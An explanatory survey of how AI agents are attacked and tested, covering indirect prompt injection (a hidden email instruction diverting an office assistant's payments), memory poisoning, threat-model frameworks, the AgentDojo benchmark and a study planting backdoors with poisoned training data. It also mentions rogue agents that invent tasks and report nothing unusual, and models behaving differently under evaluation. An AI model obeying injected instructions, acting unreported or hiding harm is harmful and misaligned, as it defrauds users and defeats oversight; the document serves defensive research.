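# Testing the security and resilience of AI agents across their lifecycle

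## What AI agents are and why their security needs research of its own

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human input. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search the web, open files, run programs, send email or move money, and it uses the result of each step in choosing the next. *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025), a study for the R Street Institute, describes a system that researches a topic across several websites, writes a report and emails it.

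Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, told the US government that the lack of a settled definition is in some ways healthy while developers are still trying out designs. Its working description is a system that can determine what actions to take and then take them. The security problem comes from this ability to act, since manipulating an agent produces a bad action rather than the bad answer a chatbot would give. Testing an agent's security means finding out what an outsider can make it do. Testing its resilience means finding out whether it keeps working acceptably under attack or failure, and whether it returns to a sound state afterwards.

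### How an agent runs

Most agents work in the same cycle, which *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents that manage computer infrastructure, describes. The system receives a goal. The model works from its context, which is all the text it currently has as input: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents and results added so far. It selects a tool and the details to pass to it, such as a message's recipient and body. The tool runs, its result is added to the context, and the model chooses again until it judges the goal met. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the record of one run a trajectory. When agents fix faults in software projects, trajectories often exceed 40 steps.

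In their R Street study, Wong and Saade divide an AI agent into four layers. The perception layer takes in material from outside, the reasoning layer interprets it and plans, the action layer carries out the plan through tools, and the memory layer stores what happened for later use.

An AI office assistant at a small firm, for example, might read incoming email, keep notes on suppliers and colleagues, and send messages and payments. When an invoice arrives, the text of the email enters the model's context (perception). The model compares the invoice with its notes and plans to pay (reasoning), then uses the payment tool to send the money (action). The assistant records that it has paid the invoice, and to which account (memory), and starts from that note when it handles next month's invoice.

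Each layer has its own weak points. At the perception layer, Wong and Saade worry about data doctored to mislead the system, such as an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. At the reasoning layer, the weakness may lie in the model itself or in the software underneath it. In early 2024, researchers found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At the action layer, an attacker may gain the use of the agent's access rights. At the memory layer, an attacker may tamper with stored information. Wong and Saade give this layer special weight because false data that gets past perception, and that the agent stores as trusted, keeps shaping its plans and actions long afterwards.

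The layers are better for classifying risks than for showing where or when they arise. Wong and Saade place prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions, in the action layer, where it does its damage, although the hostile text enters through perception. Some of their perception risks, such as poisoned training data, arise months before an agent is first used.

### One hidden instruction, four layers

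Suppose an outsider sends the firm an email that looks like a routine supplier notice but also contains text addressed to the assistant and invisible to a human reader. The assistant loads the whole message, including the hidden text. The model may treat that text as part of its task and add a payment to the outsider to its plan. The payment tool then makes the payment with the firm's valid credentials, and the assistant saves the outsider's account number in its notes as the supplier's. When the real supplier bills the firm a month later, the money may go to the outsider's account, even though that session contains no hostile email.

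In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to divert it from its user's task. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the system. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also calls this agent hijacking. *Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 discussion paper from Singapore, describes a hypothetical attack in which the attacker edits a page on a company wiki. When an employee later asks the HR chatbot about payslips, the chatbot retrieves the page and emails the payroll file outside the company. This triggers no firewall because the chatbot uses a legitimate email tool and valid credentials.

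In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, because language models don't separate instructions from other text. He contrasts it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by writing queries in a way that stops the database engine from ever treating the form's contents as commands. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. David C prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with authority of its own, which someone with less authority can trick into using that authority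 for them.

His argument is about guarantees. Developers can still make attacks harder by training models to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or by marking the data off from the rest of the input. Reasoning about architecture cannot establish how much harder these measures make attacks, so this has to be tested.

### Why ordinary software tests miss these failures

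A conventional test gives a program a fixed input and checks the output against the right answer. This assumes that the same input gives the same output and that a test either passes or fails. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, starts from the premise that neither assumption holds for agents. If the office assistant receives the same invoice twice, it may pay the first time and ask its user a question the second. Both responses may be acceptable, so the tester has no single right answer to compare them against.

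One clean run is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a certain hostile email works on the assistant 3% of the time. About one time in twenty, 100 test runs with that email would show no failures, and the developers might well declare the assistant safe. An attacker who could send the email 100 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

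Agents are also harder to test because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. Dangerous inputs to a web form enter through known fields, but an attacker can reach an agent through any email, attachment, web page or tool result. David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack to get past a filter for known bad phrases. Passing tests based on old attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones.

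An agent's errors can also take longer to surface. A traditional program often stops with an error at the point where it goes wrong, but Huo and colleagues describe agents that misread an instruction in the first step and carry on, so the damage shows only at the end of the trajectory. The assistant's closing message ("invoice settled") doesn't show where the money went, so a test that checks only that message will miss the error. If the agent has memory, the delay can last weeks. Anthropic describes an agent that saves a false item during routine work. By the time the agent acts on it, filters have long since scanned and cleared the input, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted context. Researchers call this memory poisoning when it is deliberate, and a test that ends with the session cannot detect it.

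Current tests of AI agents rarely cover security or resilience. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance, resilience, privacy or similar requirements. Most of those tests concerned security, and far fewer concerned resilience. This is partly because few agent frameworks let testers make a tool time out on purpose to see what happens. Developers also have no accepted standard for deciding when they have tested enough.

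Some agent failures involve no attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an agent told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes both sets without exceeding its permissions, but the user wanted to delete only the emails that met both conditions. Anthropic observes that the seven sample incidents in NIST's guide to incident response all begin with "an attacker", so a security team working from that guide would have no category for this failure.

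### What a success rate measures

A result from an attack test means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the office assistant, one threat model might describe a stranger who wants a payment, can send email and knows nothing about the system's instructions. Another might describe an employee who can edit the assistant's notes directly. An assistant that resists the stranger well could still be easy for the employee to attack.

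Once testers have stated a threat model, they can measure the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. They also need to define "successful", and NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows a common definition. NIST's staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

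The model in those tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, is long out of date, but the results still show how much a measured success rate depends on the attacks used. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the tasks, and when they tried them on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. An adaptive attack is one that someone revises in response to the particular defence or model it faces. The 11% figure accurately measured how the model fared against old attacks, but it was a poor guide to the model's security because real attackers can adapt.

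Repeating the attacks also raised their success rate. Across five malicious tasks, the average was 57% on one attempt and 80% when NIST made 25 attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the average to nearly 100%. The lower figure suggests that some attacks almost never worked, even when repeated, while others worked nearly every time. The tasks also varied in severity, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, so the average shows how often attacks succeed but very little about how much harm they would do.

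### From design to retirement

Attackers can target an agent before it starts operating. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) divide the life of such a system into 32 stages, from data sourcing to shutdown. They start a new stage wherever there is a marked change in who could interfere, what is exposed, or how someone could reach it. They concede that 32 stages take effort to work with and suggest that organisations adopt the model gradually, but warn that anyone who skips a stage inherits the risk it covers. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has five phases, which Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists as design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Six cyber agencies from Australia,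 the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom use four in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): designing, developing, deploying and operating.

Eight stages is a workable middle number for testing agents. The weaknesses below come mostly from the six agencies and from Batzolis and colleagues, and are applied here to the office assistant.

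| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The firm decides what the assistant may touch | It grants access to every inbox and account |
| Training | The developer trains the model on data and human ratings | Someone corrupts the ratings that shape its behaviour |
| Assembly from components | Engineers connect email, notes and payment tools | A supplier alters a tool after the engineers approved it |
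| Testing | Testers attack a copy in isolation | The model behaves differently under evaluation |
| Deployment | The firm connects live accounts | The system checks permissions at start-up and never again |
| Operation | The assistant reads, pays and remembers | A hidden instruction diverts it |
| Recovery | Staff stop it and restore an earlier version | The restored version still reads the altered notes |
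| Retirement | The firm switches it off | Its access keys still work |

Oversight is uneven across these stages. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the EU's AI Act and two widely used risk frameworks by the stage they apply to. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and model-building concern choices, such as which data to collect, while all 22 on later stages require evidence such as documents, logs and incident reports. The sorting involved judgement, and other analysts might place some provisions differently. Still, a firm that buys an AI office assistant can meet all its requirements while knowing almost nothing about how the developer trained the underlying model.

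### What Wong and Saade asked Congress to fund

Wong and Saade ask for public money for research on agent security, although the R Street Institute, where they are researchers, favours free markets and limited government. They grant that companies have strong incentives to secure their own products, but argue that many agent risks cut across products from different companies and have no clear owner. These risks include hijacked models, poisoned memory and unplanned behaviour among several interacting agents. Wong and Saade therefore see a "limited but essential role" for the federal government in supporting foundational research and making the key findings public. They call for adversarial testing, risk modelling specific to agents, and resilience evaluations of features such as memory integrity and autonomous decision-making. They suggest competitive grants, interdisciplinary research hubs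 and partnerships with industry.

The ownership argument fits well with how companies build agents. *Securing Agentic AI* describes a typical arrangement in which one company makes the model, another supplies the software for building and running agents, and a third runs the agent on its own data. No single party can guarantee the agent's security. If the office assistant pays a fraudster, the model's developer can blame the firm for granting broad permissions, and the firm can blame the developer because the model followed a stranger's instructions.

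Anthropic is more confident in the market. It argues that incentives broadly favour security, because large customers demand it before they hand over sensitive work, and it warns against rules that would lock in designs too early. But in its response to NIST's 2026 consultation on agent security, it also said that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, and it asked the government to help develop one. The think tank wants much the same kind of shared measurement.

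The three lines of research depend on one another. A risk model of the office assistant would identify a payment to a new account as the outcome of concern, and a stranger's email as a likely route to it. Adversarial testing would then measure how often attackers who adapt succeed by that route. A resilience evaluation would start from the successful attacks and measure how soon someone notices, how much money leaves in the meantime, and whether staff can find and remove the false entry in the notes. Expected loss is roughly the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the loss per success. Risk modelling estimates the number of attempts and identifies which losses to count, adversarial testing measures the success rate, and resilience evaluation shows how far quick detection and repair can reduce the loss per success.

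## Risk models written for agents

A risk model is a structured account of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. These three parts come from *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on nuclear power plant safety. They treated risk as a set of triplets ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do.

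Kaplan and Garrick advised against multiplying *p* by *x* and keeping only the product. Suppose the office assistant has a 10% chance each year of losing $5,000 to a false invoice, and a 0.1% chance of losing $500,000 because someone has tampered with its payment tool. The expected loss is $500 a year in both cases, but the firm would easily survive the first loss and might not survive the second.

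They also separated risk from hazard, a source of danger considered without its likelihood. They suggested that an analyst who doesn't know how often something happens give a range of possible frequencies and say how much weight each deserves. For example, a firm that has never recorded a hostile email can still estimate that it will receive between one and 50 a year. The main published risk models for agents describe scenarios in detail and damage in general terms, but they leave even rough estimates of probability to their users.

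### Where STRIDE runs short

Among older methods, writers on agents most often start from STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. Its name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer draws the system as a set of processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then checks each part for the threats that apply to it. STRIDE contains no probabilities either.

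Agents are hard to place on such a drawing. *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox, points out that one agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. It may also be a trusted insider in one process and a potentially hostile outsider in another. The office assistant is a trusted insider when it pays a bill, and it still uses its own valid credentials after a hidden instruction has diverted it. An engineer could file that attack under elevation of privilege, since a stranger gains the use of the firm's payment rights. That label is accurate, but a tester couldn't learn from it that the attack came in through a sentence in an email. Specialists disagree about whether to extend the old frameworks or write new ones.

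### OWASP's ten categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), best known for its lists of the most serious flaws in web software, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes the list as the work of more than 100 experts and a starting point for people who build and defend agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the project, introduced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The review board included specialists from NIST, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute.

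A team using the list goes through the categories, decides which ones its agent is exposed to, and chooses from the recommended defences. The table goes through the categories for the office assistant. Its definitions condense those in the slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026).

| Category | What it covers | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | Hidden text in an email adds a payment to the plan |
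| Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it may legitimately use | The payment tool sends real money to the wrong account |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | It still holds a login that the owner lent it for another job |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component alters the agent's behaviour | An update to the email connector brings in hostile instructions |
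| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Little exposure unless it can run scripts |
| Memory and context poisoning | False content steers the agent's later behaviour | The outsider's account number sits in the notes as the supplier's |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None while it works alone |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None yet, but a bookkeeping agent would copy the wrong account number |
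| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds reliable | The owner approves a payment that the assistant has "checked" |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | It invents a task, carries it out and reports nothing unusual |

The most useful row for this firm is probably the one on human trust. The obvious remedy after a fraudulent payment, having the owner approve every payment to a new account, can fail. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment meets company policy, but a poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, so the worker approves a fraudulent payment. The owner of the small firm could be misled in the same way if the assistant compared the invoice with its own altered notes. A tester thinking only of the previous month's attack might well miss this.

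The table also shows how much the categories overlap. The single hidden instruction in the office example hijacks the agent's goal, misuses a tool and poisons the memory, and next month it may also exploit the owner's trust. This overlap does little harm in a checklist, but an analyst who gave each category a probability and added up the losses would count the same stolen money several times.

Some failures fit none of the ten definitions well. Suppose a supplier sends a reminder, and the assistant mistakes it for a second invoice and pays twice. Nobody attacked the assistant, no component was faulty, and it stayed within its task. The nearest category is rogue agents, but that name doesn't suit a misreading. The categories also describe how problems start and spread, so they give the firm little help with recovery when a restored assistant keeps reading the altered notes. The size of the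 loss depends on the firm's payment limit, which the list doesn't cover.

On probability, the list offers evidence that some of these things have happened. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named incident to six of the ten categories, but none to identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust. They call the risks the "lived experience" of the first users of agents, which is too strong for some of the examples. The incident under unexpected code execution, for instance, was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security against Auto-GPT, an early agent. A demonstration proves that a scenario is possible, which helps answer Kaplan and Garrick's first question, but it is almost no evidence of how often attackers do the same.

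### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides the system up before listing any threats. Huang (2025) presented it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published that February through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang reviewed STRIDE and five other frameworks and concluded that all of them lacked guidance on threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. They also offered little guidance on agents that collude or exploit one another.

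The bottom layer is the foundation model. The next four layers up are data operations (including the stores an agent searches), the frameworks developers use to build agents, the infrastructure the agent runs on, and the tools for evaluating and monitoring it. The sixth layer, security and compliance, applies to all the others. The seventh is the ecosystem of users, business applications and other agents. Huang lists between six and 13 threats for each layer, 50 in all.

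An assessor works through six steps:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers.
2. Pick out the threats on each layer's list that apply.
3. Look for threats that cross from one layer to another.
4. Assess the likelihood and impact of each threat and rank them.
5. Plan defences.
6. Put the defences in place, keep monitoring and update the model.

The third step is the main improvement over a plain list of threats. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent and puts false data into the agent's data store. The model then learns from the false data at its next update. A team that examined each layer separately could find all three weaknesses and still not see that they form one attack. For the office assistant, someone could also attack the monitoring layer by corrupting the logs that the owner relies on to check payments, a threat with no category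 of its own in OWASP's ten.

The framework is dated in one respect, because none of its seven threat lists includes prompt injection by name. Huang does name it when discussing design patterns, as a danger for conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs. An assessor would have to classify the hidden email under broader entries such as "agent goal manipulation". OWASP's list puts the equivalent danger first. The two can be used together, and *MAESTRO*, an online reference for the method, presents it as a complement to OWASP's threat taxonomy.

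Huang's fourth step covers all of Kaplan and Garrick's questions in principle. He tells assessors to use "the risk measurement and risk matrix", but the article provides no scale, no figures and no method for estimating likelihood. Two teams could therefore follow the steps and rank the same threats in opposite orders.

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a working prototype agent for monitoring computer networks and used the method's seven layers to find and assess its weaknesses. Their paper shares the main title *Securing Agentic AI* with Singapore's discussion paper. Routine use seems to lag behind. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) report that security teams repeatedly describe having agents in production without threat models to match, which Leath and Huang don't attribute to a lack of knowledge.

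### Ten principles from Singapore

The third model starts from defences. It comes from a report on managing the risks of agents, published in July 2026 as a companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). This second Singapore Consensus is an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report pairs ten hazards with ten principles and sorts the principles into three stages of an agent's life.

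Three principles apply to design and development. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Traceable identity means being able to tell which agent did what, and on whose behalf. Auditability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct the agent's actions.

Testing and deployment has another three. Validated deployment means defining release criteria that match the agent's autonomy and setting. Adversarial resilience is the capacity to withstand, detect and recover from attacks. Multi-agent stability is the capacity to avoid failures that arise only when agents interact.

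The remaining four apply once the agent is running. Runtime assurance means checking that the agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. Interruptibility means people can stop it and reverse what it did. Legibility means people can understand its decisions. Human oversight means a person decides at set points, depending on the risk and whether the action can be undone.

Casper and Mindermann divide the work under each principle among the companies involved, which neither STRIDE nor OWASP's ten headings do. For runtime assurance, the agent's developer creates saved states of its memory and checks new information before the agent stores it. The firm using the agent sets the rules for keeping and restoring memories. The cloud provider isolates each session and clears it afterwards. Whoever watches for changes in behaviour must not rely on the agent's own reports. In the office assistant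 example, each party would have a job in repairing the altered notes, and a party that neglected its job would find it harder to blame the others.

The principles also cover failures without an attacker. A way to reverse payments is as useful after a double payment as after a fraud.

The contributors used research and developers' documentation to learn what companies do, and laws, standards and official guidance to learn what authorities ask for. When several organisations had independently adopted or recommended the same practice, the contributors took this as a sign of convergence. They found the most agreement at the design stage and fewer established techniques for testing and deployment.

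The contributors took their hazards partly from OWASP's Top 10 and partly from the six cyber agencies' guidance, so the overlap between these documents isn't independent confirmation. Similarly, if five companies isolate their agents from the rest of the network, their agreement shows that the practice is feasible and popular, but not how many attacks it stops.

Casper and Mindermann call the findings exploratory and state what they leave out. The companion report doesn't cover retirement, so it excludes the office assistant's forgotten access keys. It also doesn't cover agents that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as their developers built them, or harm that spreads to people with no part in an agent's operation. It concentrates on defences against known hazards, and the contributors list discovering new ones as an open problem. Its table of hazards gives scenarios and broad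 consequences but no likelihoods.

### Scoring severity

OWASP's *AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks* scores a weakness in a particular agent from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP applies the score to ten "core risks" that only partly match its Top 10, so even its own categories haven't settled. For example, untraceability is a core risk without a heading in the Top 10, and human trust is in the Top 10 but isn't a core risk.

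The calculation starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry already uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP then adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities, on the reasoning that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act. A flaw that exposes a database is bad in a passive reporting tool. It is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor. In symbols:

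uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

To get the factor sum, the assessor rates ten features of the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the ratings. The features are autonomy, reach of tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, variability of behaviour, opacity, lasting memory, ability to change identity, links with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak or absent defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

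In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, which concerns memory, a disgruntled employee with high access rights poisons the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8, which is 4.2 below the maximum. The agent's features add up to 7.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, so the agent adds 4.2 × (7.5 ÷ 10) × 0.97, or about 3.1, to the score. The final score is 8.9, assuming no defences. The other nine examples follow the same steps.

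| Core risk | CVSS | Factor sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
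| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Assessors rate the ten features by judgement, using a written guide, and none of the inputs is a measured probability. OWASP describes the floor of 0.67 for strong defences as a provisional value that its designers agreed on and will adjust as organisations report results. CVSS also rests on human expert opinion, according to NIST (2022), which examined how well the scoring equation of an earlier version captured the views of the CVSS maintainers.

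The threat multiplier comes closest to a likelihood, but it reflects only whether an exploit exists and whether anyone is using it, not how often. If attackers began exploiting the flaw in the memory example every day, the score would rise only from 8.9 to 9.0. OWASP defends the small gap between the multipliers 0.97 and 1.00 by arguing that attacks on agents are often written in plain language, so anyone who has seen a demonstration can soon copy it. This is a reasonable argument about how quickly attacks could start, but it doesn't address how many there will be.

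The scores also separate the risks less than the CVSS ratings do. CVSS puts three of the ten examples in the "critical" band, three in "high", three in "medium" and one in "low". After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a firm with all ten problems would learn only that seven take priority over the other three. OWASP also expects the uplift to change the rankings significantly, but in its examples only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places.

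Applied literally, the formula can give a high score to a harmless flaw. A flaw with a CVSS score of zero would score 8.7 in the agent from the tool misuse example, only because that agent has so many risky features.

A small judgement can also change the severity rating. In the goal manipulation example, the assessor gives the assistant the full 1.0 for self-modification because it updates its own goals as the attacker manipulates it. The scoring guide, however, reserves 1.0 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A stricter assessor might choose 0.5, which would lower the overall score from 7.1 (high) to 6.7 (medium).

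Limiting that assistant's memory to a single session would also take half a point off the factor sum and lower the score to 6.7. The scores can help a firm decide what to fix first, even if it doesn't trust their exact values. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. For the office assistant, that might mean limiting the payment tool to a fixed list of accounts.

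An organization can't use OWASP's scores to estimate its losses. OWASP warns that the scale is ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, and that users shouldn't average scores. Multiplying a score by a number of attacks is meaningless for the same reason. The project is also working on decision trees that would lead an assessor to a course of action without a number.

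### Are lists of dangers any use without frequencies?

The objection to all these models is that they list hazards without estimating risk. Suppose the small firm can afford only one improvement this year, either restricting payments to known accounts or paying someone to check the assistant's notes every week. OWASP's headings support both. To choose between them, the owner needs at least a rough estimate of the expected loss from each kind of attack, which depends on how often the attack occurs. Insurers need the same information, and Casper and Mindermann say methods for pricing agent failures are still at an early stage.

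Incident reports alone don't show how often incidents occur. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, OWASP now cites documented incidents, vendors' advisories and catalogued software flaws as evidence that agents are a current risk. These sources provide counts, but to calculate a frequency, an analyst also needs to know how many agents were running, for how long, and what they had access to.

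Defenders of the lists can reply that the lists are meant to show testers where to look. In OWASP's 2025 press release, Sotiropoulos stresses practical guidance drawn from real attacks. Testers can't measure the success rate of an attack they haven't thought of. The memory poisoning category, unlike a chatbot's test suite, gives a team reason to plant a false note in one session and look for its effects in the next.

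Last year's share of attacks by each route is also a poor forecast once a firm has changed its defenses in response, because attackers can switch routes. A thief who finds the email route closed may well try the payment connector, whereas strengthening one pump in a nuclear plant doesn't make the pump next to it fail more often.

This reply is more convincing about testing than about spending. Attackers change their methods, which is a good reason to distrust a precise probability, but Kaplan and Garrick's method never required one. The owner could estimate a wide range of probabilities for each route, revise it after tests and incidents, and still find that one improvement is clearly the better buy. For example, a limit on payments to new accounts caps the loss from several routes, so it may be worth having even if the owner doesn't know which route a thief would take.

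Researchers could test the claim that lists help testers by giving two teams the same agent, giving only one team the list, and comparing the flaws they find. Neither Huang's article nor the launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues reports such a trial.

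## Fixed attack tests from training data to tool use

A fixed attack test measures how often attempts to cause a particular harm succeed. The tester decides in advance what the user will ask the agent to do, where hostile content will enter, and which harmful outcome counts as a successful attack. Afterwards, the tester checks whether the harm happened and whether the agent still completed the user's task. Only the agent changes from one run to the next, so anyone with the test can repeat it on a newer model and compare the results.

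For the office assistant, the task might be to pay this week's five invoices. One of the five emails contains a hidden instruction, and the harmful outcome is any payment to the outsider's account. A short program then searches the simulated bank's records for that payment and for the five legitimate ones. It checks for the legitimate payments because an assistant that refused to use the bank would avoid the harmful payment but fail the task.

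### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses four simulated workplaces that follow this plan and contain dummy data. Each workplace has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
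| Slack (team messages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals, each paired with 16 to 40 user tasks. A model vulnerable to one Workspace goal could fail 40 cases for the same reason, so the cases provide less evidence than 629 independent tests would.

The software inserts hostile text into placeholders in emails, files and web pages, in places where an outsider could realistically write. For each user task, the designers also recorded a correct sequence of tool calls, so the software can put the attack where the agent will look. When the agent finishes, a program compares the state of the workplace before and after. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a second language model as the judge, because an attack strong enough to hijack the agent might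 also hijack the judge.

The tests measure the attack success rate and two kinds of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. Most of the 2024 models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility when attacked, so an attacker who failed to steal anything could still keep the agent from completing the user's task.

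The other results from 2024 are now out of date. Every model solved fewer than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents, and a separate detector cut that to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that an agent is incompetent rather than secure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's control for this, in which the tester gives the agent the malicious task as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do it even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of security.

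Researchers still use AgentDojo, in extended forms. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that it has more than 900 combinations of tasks and goals, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* provides a version through the UK government's library of evaluations. Newer tests cover other kinds of agent. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Two of them, OS-Harm and WASP, cover agents that operate a computer through its screen. The paper reports that none of the eight covers coding agents or checks whether the agent's final message hides the harm from the user.

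### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also target an agent long before it has tools, by tampering with the text used to train its model. The usual aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many malicious documents this takes. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

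Their experiment has the same parts as an AgentDojo case. The task is to continue ordinary text, the hostile content enters through the training data, and the harmful outcome is that the model outputs gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers ran each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, to check for both harm and normal function.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in this experiment. Few attackers could get that much text into a training set. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more data.

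Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents constant instead. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

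With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200.

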